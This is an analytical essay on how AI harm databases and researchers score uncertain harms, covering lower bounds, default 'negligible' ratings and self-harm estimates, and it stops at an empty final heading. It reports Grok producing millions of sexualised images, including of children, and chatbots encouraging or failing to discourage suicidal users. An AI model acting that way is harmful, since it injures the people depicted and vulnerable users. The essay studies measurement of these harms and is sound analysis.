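# Who benefits when uncertain AI harms are scored low

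## What a harm score is, and two opposite meanings of "conservative"

Researchers, companies and governments keep records of harm involving artificial intelligence, and many of these records grade each case. A harm score is a number or level that records how severe a harm was, or how much harm occurred in total. The evidence often doesn't settle the right score, but whoever fills in the record still has to enter one. Entering the lowest score that fits the evidence guards against exaggeration, though it can make a large harm look small. Some laws and company policies apply only above a set level of harm, so the choice of score can also affect whether they apply.

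A case from the start of 2026 has unusually good data. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X, and in late December 2025 users began asking it to undress people in photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported for The New York Times that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The newspaper used two AI models to analyse 525,000 of them, one to detect women and one to detect sexual images, and staff checked a selection by hand. Its "conservative" estimate was that at least 41 percent of all the images, or 1.8 million, were most likely sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a group that researches online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period. According to the table in The Decoder's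 *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of these were sexualised images of men, women or children. The same share of the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period is about 3 million.

The figure of 1.8 million is a lower bound, the smallest value consistent with the evidence. The Times counted only women and only nine days, so a count of everybody over eleven days should be higher. Three million is a point estimate, a single best guess at the true value. The full 4.6 million is an upper bound, the largest value consistent with the evidence, and a crude one, since about a third of CCDH's sample was not sexual at all. Each figure is defensible, but a reader who finds "1.8 million" in a spreadsheet without the words "at least" cannot tell which of the three it is, and will probably take it for the best guess, which is 1.2 million higher. Scoring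 low means recording an uncertain harm at or near its lower bound, and scoring high means recording it at or near its upper bound.

Even "the lower bound" can be ambiguous. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000 overall. If an assessor accepts only documented images, the lower bound is 101. Another assessor might accept the sampling method, allow only for sampling error, and calculate a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, which gives a lower bound nearly 190 times as high.

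Many harm scores are levels instead of counts. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a proposed method for assessing AI risk, defines severity as the magnitude or intensity of an AI system's negative impacts. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, a database of reported incidents, rates severity separately for ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats these ratings as ordinal, meaning that a higher level is worse than a lower one, but by no fixed amount. In that analysis, a 0 means the tracker records no positive severity for a given kind of harm, which could be because the case was harmless or because nobody had information about it.

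A default value is what an assessor or a piece of software records when information is missing. It need not be zero. Canada's pesticide regulator, PMRA, recommended in 2003 that assessors enter half the detection limit when a laboratory found no residue on a treated crop. For AI, by contrast, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) reported in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that analysts have no agreed way to treat incident data or compare it over time. They list reading missing data as absence of harm among the basic problems with raw incident counts. A low score may therefore come from a written rule, a data format's default, or the lack of a report, and these have different remedies.

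A severity threshold is a level of harm above which a duty, restriction or response applies. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI, that tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or to a billion dollars in damage. Suppose investigators of a failure could document 60 deaths and serious injuries but estimated the likely total at 140. Under such a threshold, the point estimate of 140 would trigger the law, but the lower bound of 60 would not.

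### Three uncertainties behind one number

An assessor can be unsure whether a harm occurred, whether AI caused it, or how large it was. With Grok, the cause is easy to establish because the chatbot's own account posted the images. The size is uncertain in the way just described. It is harder to establish whether each image harmed somebody. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH cautioned that it had not examined the original photographs or the users' prompts and had not determined consent. Its definition of a sexualised image also included people in underwear or swimwear. The estimate of three million sexualised images therefore cannot be read as a count of violations, even with a better sample.

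In lawsuits over suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots, by contrast, nobody disputes the size of the harm, which is one death in each case, but the cause is disputed. Mengesha and colleagues recount that the plaintiffs allege the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards and contributed to mental health problems. Scoring low has a much harsher effect here, because an assessor who scores low on cause records no AI harm at all, while one who scores low on size still records the case with a smaller number.

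The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, handles both doubts through its entry rule. It accepts any "alleged" harm or near harm in which an AI system is "implicated", in the wording that Sidhu and colleagues quote, so an entry doesn't confirm that the harm happened or that AI caused it. Mengesha and colleagues treat the number of recorded cases as a "hard lower bound", arguing that true harm cannot fall below what the databases already hold. That reasoning is sound if the recorded cases are genuine, but if a court later finds that a chatbot played no part in a recorded death, the count was one too high. Unreported cases probably far outnumber mistaken ones, since Mengesha and colleagues also judge that news-based databases capture only a fraction of AI harms. The bound is therefore a good working assumption, but it depends on that judgement about unreported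 cases as well as on logic.

A single severity number can't show how uncertain the harm is, but some classification schemes do record uncertainty. In the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which sorts incidents by what went wrong technically, annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential".

### "Conservative" in statistics and in safety regulation

Assessors who score low and assessors who score high both often call their results conservative. Statisticians use the word to mean "do not overclaim". A conservative statistical test raises false alarms less often than its stated rate but misses more real effects, and a critic will struggle to show that a conservative count is too high. The Times used the word in this sense. Safety regulators use it to mean "do not under-protect". *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues,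 2018) follows the usage of chemical risk assessors, for whom a conservative estimate is "on the safe side", meaning probably worse than the truth.

Food safety uses "conservative" in both senses. Laboratory instruments cannot detect a contaminant below a certain concentration, called the detection limit, so when a test finds nothing, someone must decide what number to enter. One option is zero. *Lower bound estimate*, an entry in the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) glossary, calls this "a conservative way of calculating exposure". *Imputation of non-detect measurements*, which documents an exposure model from the Dutch public health institute (RIVM), calls it "an optimistic modelling choice". Another option is to enter the detection limit itself, as if every undetected contaminant were present just below it. The RIVM documentation reserves "conservative" for this option, while EFSA's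 glossary entry *upper bound estimate* says it gives "the most pessimistic estimate of exposure".

| Number entered for an undetected contaminant | EFSA's glossary | RIVM's documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | "conservative" | "optimistic" |
| The full limit | "most pessimistic" | "conservative" |

The two institutions agree on the arithmetic but use "conservative" differently. EFSA's own usage is also inconsistent, because Benford and colleagues, who use the word to mean erring on the side of safety, were writing as its Scientific Committee.

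Both meanings of "conservative" describe caution about a claim, but the claims differ. Someone who wants to avoid overclaiming that a product is harmful will lean toward the lower bound, while someone who wants to avoid overclaiming that it is safe will lean toward the upper bound, which a statistician would also call conservative. Which bound counts as conservative therefore depends on which claim is being tested, and that depends on who has to prove what.

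### Two standards of proof and the errors they guard against

An evidentiary standard is a rule that a harm counts only once somebody has shown it to a set level of proof. It guards against false alarms, which lead to restrictions on harmless things. The U.S. Supreme Court applied such a standard in 1980 to benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the workplace limit from 10 parts per million to 1 without finding that 10 was dangerous, and the Court struck the new limit down. Justice Stevens, joined on this point by two colleagues, wrote that OSHA had to show that a significant risk at 10 parts per million was at least "more likely than not". This was a modest level of proof, and Stevens added that the agency needed nothing close to scientific certainty and did not have to wait for deaths. Stricter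 standards miss more harms. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard leads to systematic neglect of certain AI risks, and that calls for "evidence-based policy" helped to delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels. What a regulator accepts as evidence also matters a lot. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulation and adversarial testing alongside observed harms, so a risk can meet the standard before anyone gets hurt.

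A precautionary standard allows protective action before anyone has proved harm, or requires whoever makes or uses a thing to show first that it is safe. It guards against missed harm, meaning injury that earlier action would have prevented. Under OSHA's precautionary policy on carcinogens, the agency presumed that no level of exposure was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and set the limit as low as industry could feasibly go. When it proposed the benzene rule, it asked the public whether 1 part per million was the lowest feasible limit, but not whether 10 posed a significant risk. Such a policy spares workers the wait for proof, but employers may pay for a reduction that protects nobody. The plurality of justices objected that the policy had let OSHA avoid showing that a stricter limit was needed.

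Governments that regulate AI risk the same two errors. According to Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting slowly may expose citizens to harm, while acting without a robust technical understanding may produce bad rules.

Neither standard settles whether an assessor should score low or high. The benzene ruling put the burden of proof on the regulator, OSHA. But according to ELR's case summary, *Industrial Union Dept. AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*, the ruling left OSHA "free to use conservative assumptions" in the protective sense. The agency could lean toward higher risk estimates in its calculations if it then made the required finding.

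### Estimates and decisions

Much of the trouble comes from using one number as both an estimate and a decision. An estimate describes how much harm there was, while a decision about what to do should also account for the consequences of being wrong. Benford and colleagues have assessors describe the range of possible answers and how likely each is, and leave decision-makers to settle what to do about the uncertainty. An assessor can then report an unbiased estimate, one that errs in neither direction on average, and leave the margin of safety to whoever decides. The size of that margin depends on how much worse it is to err in one direction than the other.

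CCDH's figures for images of children can serve several decisions. A prosecutor could bring charges only over images that someone can produce in court, so the relevant number is at most 101. A child-protection agency working out how many investigators it needs would do better to plan for 23,000 images, or for 28,000 if having too few investigators would be worse than having too many. If the record holds only "101", the agency can't recover the other figures. An official who mistakes 101 for a best guess may also lower it again for uncertainty, discounting the same doubt twice. The same can happen in the other direction when an assessor scores high and the decision-maker, unaware of this, adds a further allowance.

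A US federal appeals court objected to scoring high on these grounds in 2023, when it ruled for lobster fishers against restrictions meant to protect the North Atlantic right whale. The National Marine Fisheries Service had relied on worst-case assumptions, and "it is not the province of a scientific consultant to pick whales over people," Judge Douglas Ginsburg wrote, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Right Whale Protections Not Scientifically Based, D.C. Cir. Says* (2023). By the same reasoning, a consultant should not favor people by entering the lowest figure available. However, the court was interpreting the Endangered Species Act, which it held did not permit the service to give a species the "benefit of the doubt" in this way, according to the Climate Litigation Database. Legislators remain free to write a statute that does.

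The White House's *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order of May 2025, cites the whale case and extends its approach across the federal government. Agencies may rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions only where the law requires them or they are otherwise pertinent. The order also requires staff to document uncertainty, which should help readers tell a bound from a best guess. But it has no matching sentence about overly optimistic assumptions, so it limits high scores more explicitly than low ones.

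Keeping the two jobs separate takes time, and a form with one box has no room for a range. Benford and colleagues accept that standard procedures will often build the margin into the estimate because this is quick and simple, but they require decision-makers to define how much caution they want and someone to check that the procedure delivers it. An assessor who merely calls a figure conservative has accepted some chance that the truth is worse, without saying how large that chance is or asking whether the decision-maker would accept it.

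## How AI incident databases score what they do not know

Editors at the AI Incident Database collect news stories and other public documents about an event and decide whether to record it. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's developers then use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to grade the harm described in those reports. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* puts the number of classified incidents at 1,600. Facts can be missing at any step between the news story and the severity score.

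*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving taxi that blocks an ambulance. A patient might have been on board, and the local reporter who covered the delay might never have learned what happened to them.

### Which reports get in

An editor must confirm that the story describes a specific event, that an identifiable AI system helped to cause harm or a credible near harm, and that at least one source supports the essential facts. The ambulance story easily meets these criteria because the guide treats interference with emergency vehicles as ordinarily serious enough for a record. What happened to the patient does not affect the decision at this stage.

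Some entry rules raise the count. The database accepts unproved allegations, and editors flag the doubt with words such as "reportedly" in the title. A chart of record counts omits those words, so an unproved allegation weighs as much as a court finding. Editors also admit near harms, so some records describe events in which nobody got hurt. For example, an event counts if a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down.

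Other rules lower the count. Suppose a study finds that a pricing algorithm charged one group of customers more on average, but doesn't identify the specific transactions. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, editors file it as an "issue", the database's term for a hazard without a qualifying event, until someone can trace the underlying cases. Until then, the harm adds nothing to the incident count, however strong the statistics are. The distinction isn't firm, though. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues write in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the database does index some harms to society as a whole, such as the claim that YouTube recommended election-fraud content disproportionately to people who already doubted the election.

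A single record can also cover many harms. Under the guide, editors should not create a separate record for every post, image or transaction in a campaign, so a handful of entries could cover the millions of Grok images. Hoffmann (2025) notes in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that the database holds more separate harms than entries, partly because some entries follow news accounts that bundle related events. This is convenient for anyone looking up a case, but the number of entries understates the number of harms.

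Missing news coverage probably lowers the incident count more than anything else. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language news, and to under-represent harms inside private organisations or to marginalised groups. They warn that a lack of records is not evidence that a sector or country has no incidents. These gaps result from missing reports, not from the database's entry rules, and measuring them requires an independent estimate of the total number of incidents to compare with the count.

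### Whether AI made the difference

Editors decide whether AI helped to cause the harm with a "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If a fallen tree had already closed the street, the ambulance would have been late anyway, so the story fails the test. The AI system need not be the only cause or the main one, so the story passes if only the robotaxi blocked the street, even if the ambulance driver had also taken a wrong turn. The word "probably" makes this a modest standard, similar to the "more likely than not" that Justice Stevens required of OSHA in the benzene case.

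Sometimes nobody can tell whether a harm would have happened without the AI. Paeth and colleagues point out that answering this means judging events that never took place, and that the device logs needed to do so may be inadequate, corrupted or destroyed. They acknowledge that the database's core editing method does not explicitly deal with this kind of uncertainty. The 2026 guide partly addresses it. Editors can note who attributed the event to AI, and if later reporting leaves the AI's role unsupported, they may have to reclassify or remove the record. As with the suicide lawsuits, doubt about cause can remove a case entirely, because a report that fails the but-for test gets no severity score.

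A stricter test would noticeably shrink the archive. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has classified more than 200 of the database's incidents using a definition from *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), which requires a clear chain of events from the AI's behaviour to the harm. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, 59 of the 82 incidents in information and communication met the definition, as did 21 of 28 in transport and storage and 7 of 15 in health and social work. Causal doubt may explain only some of the exclusions, since an incident can also fail because the technology was not AI by CSET's definition or because no identifiable person or thing was harmed.

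### From harm types to a severity level

Once the ambulance story is in the database, the tracker's software processes it. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the tool first worked. A language model read all the reports on an incident, summarised them and listed the harms they mentioned by type. In a separate step, the model rated the severity of each harm using only that list. Mylius separated the steps because commentary in the articles had contributed to wrong classifications. This design should help stop dramatic writing from raising a score, but a harm that the model leaves off the list cannot get a rating.

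The current scale covers 13 types of harm. Ten come from CSET's work, and the tracker's developers added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Each type has five levels, from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, "Negligible" also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type.

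The newspaper reported no injury to the patient, so the rule rates the incident "Negligible" for physical harm. That rating is right if the patient recovered fully, but it would be the same if the patient died because of the delay and no reporter found out. The score is low by default because the data format has no separate level for "unknown", not because anyone judged the harm to be small.

The lowest level covers three situations: the harm was trivial, the harm type was irrelevant, or nobody reported what happened. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* prints a row of raw data for a 2018 incident that harmed aeroplane passengers and crew. The incident has a 4 for physical harm and a 1 for malicious content, which was clearly irrelevant. On the tracker's numerical scale, 1 means negligible. Scoring trivial and irrelevant harms the same way barely changes a total, because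 both are close to zero. Unreported harms can be any size, so a total that counts them as negligible can be far too low.

Some harms are never rated because the scale applies only to individual incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative states that the scale does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. Hoffmann gives other examples that rarely appear as separate incidents, including the consequences of AI's energy consumption and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* reports that only one incident in an earlier version of the tracker had scored above negligible for direct environmental damage. A database of discrete events would look much the same whether the diffuse damage was small or enormous, so this count does not show that AI hardly affects the environment.

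### Direct, indirect and inferred severity

The tracker's data include harm that raters inferred as well as harm that reports state outright. In the export of 10 June 2026, when the scale still had ten harm types, each type had three severity columns. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* explains that the direct column holds harm that the record ties directly to the incident, the indirect column holds secondary harm, and the inferred column holds further severity that the rater deduced from the description. In the ambulance case, blocking the road would be the direct harm. If the newspaper had reported that the patient got worse because treatment came late, that might go under indirect harm. If it had only mentioned that the patient was having a heart attack, a rater might infer that a delay of several minutes did some damage.

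Ratings in the direct column are concentrated at the bottom of the scale. For financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents, or 78 percent, have a direct rating of 1, and only ten have a 5. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* summarises each column with a number derived from the area under a curve of cumulative ratings. The number is 0.25 if every incident is rated 1, and it rises as more incidents get higher ratings. For direct environmental harm it is 0.2499, so nearly every incident is rated 1. For financial harm it is 0.306 in the direct column and 0.368 in the inferred one. The inferred figure is at least as high as the direct figure for all ten types of harm.

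An analyst who uses only the direct column therefore, in effect, scores uncertain harms lower than one who uses the inferred column. Neither choice is simply right, because the direct column works like an evidentiary standard, while the inferred column is closer to a best guess but depends on how well a language model guesses. For physical harm, where the stakes are highest, inference raises the figure only from 0.273 to 0.277. This suggests that the model seldom infers serious injuries that the reports leave out, though it could also mean that there were few to infer.

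The same export has columns for the model's confidence and for notes on missing information. An analyst could use them to exclude "Negligible" ratings based on thin reports and see how much the results change. The export therefore contains at least some of the information needed to distinguish small harms from unknown ones, but records it separately from the severity score.

### How well raters agree

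The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which the tracker's developers tested the ratings. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on ten incidents and independently rated the severity of ten types of harm for each, which gave 100 pairs of ratings. The reviewers then settled their differences, and the developers compared the ratings of eight language models with the agreed ones.

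The measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa. To calculate it, one squares the gap between the two ratings in each pair, so that a gap of one level counts as 1 and a gap of three levels counts as 9. One then compares the total with what would be expected if each reviewer had handed out the same mix of ratings at random:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed squared disagreement ÷ squared disagreement expected by chance)

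A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reviewers' kappa for severity was 0.31, usually labeled "fair", which means their squared disagreement was 69 percent of what chance would produce. This may understate their agreement, because kappa can be low when most ratings fall on one level, as they probably did here. Even so, two informed people with the same articles and instructions often disagreed about severity, so a difference of one level in the published data should not carry much weight.

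Several models agreed with the final answers at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. That supports using a model in place of a person, but the reviewers' agreement was only 0.31, so matching it is little evidence that the scores are accurate.

The study also doesn't establish whether the severity errors lean low or high. The developers give a direction only for a different task, placing each incident in one of the risk tiers of the European Union's AI Act. Across all the models and instructions they tried, 57 percent of the errors were too low and 43 percent too high, which they describe as no strong directional bias. That seems fair, since all the errors came from the same ten incidents. But a risk tier depends largely on what a system is for, so we can't assume the same split for ratings of how badly somebody was hurt. In earlier spot checks, Mylius estimated, without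 giving a direction, that about 20 percent of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Some of the widest gaps came from sparse or inconsistent reports.

No study of this design could detect the ambulance problem. The developers told the reviewers to use only the reports, which made the comparison with the models fair. But if a death went unreported, both the reviewers and the models would miss it, and they would still agree. Detecting such errors would require a sample of incidents where someone had followed up with hospitals, courts or the people involved to find out what happened.

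### Thirteen ratings, one chart

The last step is to combine the ratings. One preset chart from the MIT AI Risk Initiative shows each incident at its highest rating in any category, which sensibly keeps a fatal crash from looking mild because it involved no breach of privacy. But taking the highest of several uncertain ratings tends to push the result upward. Suppose, for illustration, that the model has a 5 percent chance of rating any one type of harm too high, and that the errors are independent. With ten types, the chance of at least one inflated rating is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. With thirteen, it is about 49 percent. Many of those errors would not affect the incident's score, because they would still fall below its true highest rating, but the rest would raise it.

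Taking the maximum can't make up for missing information. If the model is given no information about any of the thirteen types of harm, it rates each one "Negligible", so the maximum is also "Negligible".

Charts of a single harm type have the opposite weakness, because they include every incident for which nobody reported that harm. For example, 78 percent of the incidents had a negligible direct rating for financial harm, which could wrongly suggest that a rater had looked at the losses in each case and found them small. Trends are hard to read for the same reason. The tracker's developers found that the share of "Negligible" ratings for toxic and malicious content fell each year for seven years. The content may have become worse, or reporters may have started to describe it more often. Adding up incidents across harm types also counts an incident that causes three types of harm three times.

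### An older scale with a place for "unclear"

The tracker's developers could have kept a separate level for missing information, because the scheme they built on once had one. CSET's first set of categories, from 2021, covered 100 incidents, each classified by two annotators. The options for overall severity of harm included "Unclear/unknown". The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* lists 46 incidents as negligible, 19 as minor, 16 as unclear, 12 as moderate and 6 as severe.

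Eighteen incidents were moderate or severe, but their share depends on how an analyst treats the 16 unclear ones.

| Treatment of the 16 unclear incidents | Moderate or severe | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as negligible | 18 of 99 | 18% |
| Leave them out | 18 of 83 | 22% |
| Assume all were at least moderate | 34 of 99 | 34% |

The listed incidents add up to 99 because the page shows only the five most common values for each field. At most one incident is missing. It may be rated "Critical", the level above "Severe", and including it would change each share by at most about one percentage point.

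The first row shows how the tracker's present rule would score these incidents if the reports mentioned no harm. It gives the lower bound, and the last row gives the upper bound, which is nearly twice as high. Leaving out the unclear cases assumes that they resemble the others, so it isn't neutral. They might be milder, if reporters lose interest when nobody is badly hurt, or worse, if companies and victims have reasons to keep serious cases quiet. The data can't settle this. Showing all three rows tells readers that the answer lies between 18 and 34 percent. The first row alone would give them no reason to suspect that it might be higher than 18.

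The scale also pushes scores upward by counting harm that nearly happened along with harm that did, at every level except "Negligible". An incident is "Severe" if a small number of people were gravely injured or killed, or almost were. A self-driving car that narrowly misses a pedestrian could therefore get the same level as one that kills somebody. In another database field, the annotators recorded that harm had occurred in 41 incidents, was a near miss in 15, and was unclear in 44, so some of the 18 moderate or severe incidents may have hurt nobody.

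For deaths, however, the scheme has a written rule that treats missing evidence as no death. Annotators mark "Human lives lost" as true if someone died, false if there is no evidence that anyone did, and unclear otherwise, which leaves little for "unclear" except conflicting accounts. Under this rule, they marked 8 incidents true, 92 false and none unclear, although they could not tell whether any harm had occurred in 44 of the same 100 incidents.

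The rule is easier to defend for deaths than for most harms, because journalists rarely leave a known death out of a story. When an article doesn't mention one, there usually wasn't one. The rule works less well for deaths that happen later or out of sight, such as when a patient dies in hospital a week after their ambulance was held up. "False" is also a stronger word than the evidence supports. "No death reported" would have been just as easy to record, and true in all 92 cases.

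The severity and death fields are also inconsistent. Eight incidents involved a death, which the definitions rate "Severe" or above, but at most seven incidents can have had such a rating, counting the six listed as severe and one that may be missing from the list. At least one fatal incident must therefore be rated lower or "Unclear/unknown". The annotators may have doubted that the AI system was to blame, or one of them may have made a mistake. Either way, someone searching the severity field for severe incidents would miss at least one fatal incident.

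### What raters do when they are torn

None of this shows that anyone instructed raters to score low. The AI Incident Database's editorial guide has no severity scale, and neither the tracker's published description of its scale nor CSET's published definitions include a rule for choosing between two adjacent levels. A rater torn between "Minor" and "Moderate" therefore has no instruction in these documents to pick the lower or the higher. In some software security practice, by contrast, a missing detail can mean assuming the worst.

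CSET's second edition comes closest to an evidentiary rule. Under the instructions in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, annotators record discrimination only on "clear evidence", never on expectation alone. But where accounts conflict, they must choose "unsure" instead of "no". Similarly, Hoffmann and Frase reserve the term "harm event" for cases in which harm definitely occurred. If harm did not occur but reasonably could have, the case is a "harm issue", a category that includes near misses. They left severity for a future version of their framework.

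A standard that requires harm to have definitely occurred will tend to undercount psychological harm relative to injuries and financial losses, even if annotators apply it to every type of harm with perfect consistency. A broken arm or lost money is easy to confirm. Hoffmann and Frase give the contrasting example of a child who sees a violent video on YouTube. An onlooker can see the video and the child's tears but not the psychological harm, which could be there even if the child never cries. Paeth and colleagues agree that it is inherently difficult to know whether harms of this kind definitely happened.

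One written default settles doubt in favour of the people who built or deployed a system, but it concerns intent, not severity. When it is unclear whether harm was part of a system's design or an accident of how someone used it, Hoffmann assumes it was unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. She explains that outsiders generally can't see how companies made their decisions, and suggests that future work replace the two categories with a finer scale. Because she states the assumption, a reader who disagrees with it can go back to the borderline cases and sort them differently. A reader who doubts a "Negligible" rating would first have to find out whether anyone knew what had happened.

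## Counted cases and estimated totals: chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues studied conversations in which a US user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage them. They searched two incident databases for documented cases from 2024 and 2025, then estimated each year's total independently of the databases, using figures on chatbot use. After they cleaned the data, one database held a single case for 2024, while their estimate for that year was 2.4 million conversations.

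### What the databases held

A language model read each entry in the AI Incident Database, decided whether it matched the question, and gave a low and a high figure for the number of harms. It found two matching entries in 2024, both individual suicides, and 12 in 2025. The harm count rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

Two entries explain nearly all of that jump. Of the 12 entries for 2025, six concern individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and three report safety tests in which chatbots gave bad responses. The other three are composite reports, which are articles about a pattern instead of an event. One covers a warning from the American Psychological Association and adds little to the count. The large numbers come from the other two, which cover a statement by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking,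 and a review of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote various harms. OpenAI's statement described users at risk, whether or not ChatGPT had failed them. The figure of 10,014 is therefore not a lower bound on the harm, even though the procedure was meant to produce one.

The other database is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Its software gathers news articles and may count one event as several if articles about it appear more than four days apart. The search found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed composite reports and duplicates, one suicide remained for 2024, and three cases with a combined harm count of four remained for 2025.

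### Rebuilding the estimate

The estimate multiplies the number of US chatbot users by the share who discuss suicide or self-harm in a given week, then by the share of those conversations in which the chatbot responds badly.

Mengesha and colleagues started from ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered 140 million in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18 percent were in the United States. To include users of the other main chatbots, they divided by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the group, which fell from roughly 75 to 60 percent over the period. For January 2024 this gives 140 million × 0.18 ÷ 0.75, or about 34 million weekly US users. By December 2025 the estimate was 243 million.

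OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15 percent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, the weekly total is nearly 1.3 million people worldwide, based on 850 million users, and about 50,000 for the United States in January 2024.

The researchers took the share of bad responses from OpenAI's published test results. They put it at 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, after GPT-5's release, and 8 percent from October, after an update to that model. The table redoes the calculation using a ChatGPT traffic share of 75 percent in January 2025 and straight-line growth between the known user figures.

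| Period | Average weekly US users | Relevant conversations | Undesired share | Undesired conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 51 million | 4.0 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January–July 2025 | 119 million | 5.4 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August–September 2025 | 189 million | 2.5 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October–December 2025 | 227 million | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |

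The three rows for 2025 add up to 12.3 million relevant conversations and 4.1 million undesired ones, close to the published 12 million and 4 million.

On these assumptions, undesired conversations peaked at about 645,000 in July 2025 and fell to about 126,000 in December, slightly fewer than in January 2024. The annual totals do not show this reversal, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period. They report that harm increased, which is true of the yearly totals, but it was probably falling by the end of 2025.

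### Which assumptions matter

The share of undesired responses is the weakest input. OpenAI deliberately chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong, and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) refers to the "extremely low prevalence" of undesired responses in live use, but gives no figure. If chatbots failed a tenth as often in ordinary use as in the tests, the totals would fall by 90 percent, to 240,000 and 400,000, but would still grow 1.7-fold from one year to the next.

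The 0.15 percent figure could be wrong in either direction. It leaves out people who only hint at suicidal thoughts, and the calculation counts a user with several such conversations in a week only once. But the figure may also include false positives, which OpenAI says a detection system for something so rare has to tolerate. The researchers also applied this October 2025 figure as far back as January 2024. An earlier measurement may not exist, since OpenAI's investigators did not at first search conversations for signs of self-harm, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

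A constant US share of 18 percent is also doubtful, because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes an increasingly global user base. If the US share fell from 20 to 16 percent between the two years, relevant conversations would have grown 2.4-fold instead of threefold.

None of this has much effect on harm per conversation, which is the number of undesired conversations divided by the number of relevant ones. The user numbers, the US share and the 0.15 percent appear in both, so they cancel. That leaves only the undesired share, which was 60 percent in 2024 and averaged 33 percent in 2025. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore rests almost entirely on OpenAI's tests of its own models.

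Those tests give different estimates of how much the models improved. OpenAI reports that compliance in its automated self-harm evaluation rose from 77 to 91 percent between the August and October versions of GPT-5, which cuts failures by about 61 percent. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) implies cuts of 47 percent for conversations about self-harm intent and 44 percent for requests for instructions. When OpenAI published scores for the same two versions in November, both scored 89.3 percent on intent. Clinicians found that the October version gave 52 percent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, an earlier model, whereas a fall from 60 to 8 percent is a cut of 87 percent.

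Mengesha and colleagues also applied OpenAI's improvements to every chatbot, including other companies' products that did not receive OpenAI's updates. A harsher calculation would assume that ChatGPT improved only by the 52 percent that clinicians found, starting in August 2025, and that other chatbots did not improve. That gives about 6 million undesired conversations in 2025 instead of 4 million, and an average undesired share of 49 percent. This share is still below 60 percent, so the direction of the finding is fairly robust, but its size depends on these assumptions.

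It could still fail for particular groups. Most of the high-profile suicide cases involve teenagers, who are drawn to companion chatbots built to agree with their users. Character.AI, the largest of these services, grew from 28 to 45 million monthly users between 2024 and 2025. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing such platforms separately.

Later announcements give little information about absolute rates. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%", but gives no starting rate or new prevalence figure. That could mean a rise from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90 percent.

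### Bad responses and deaths

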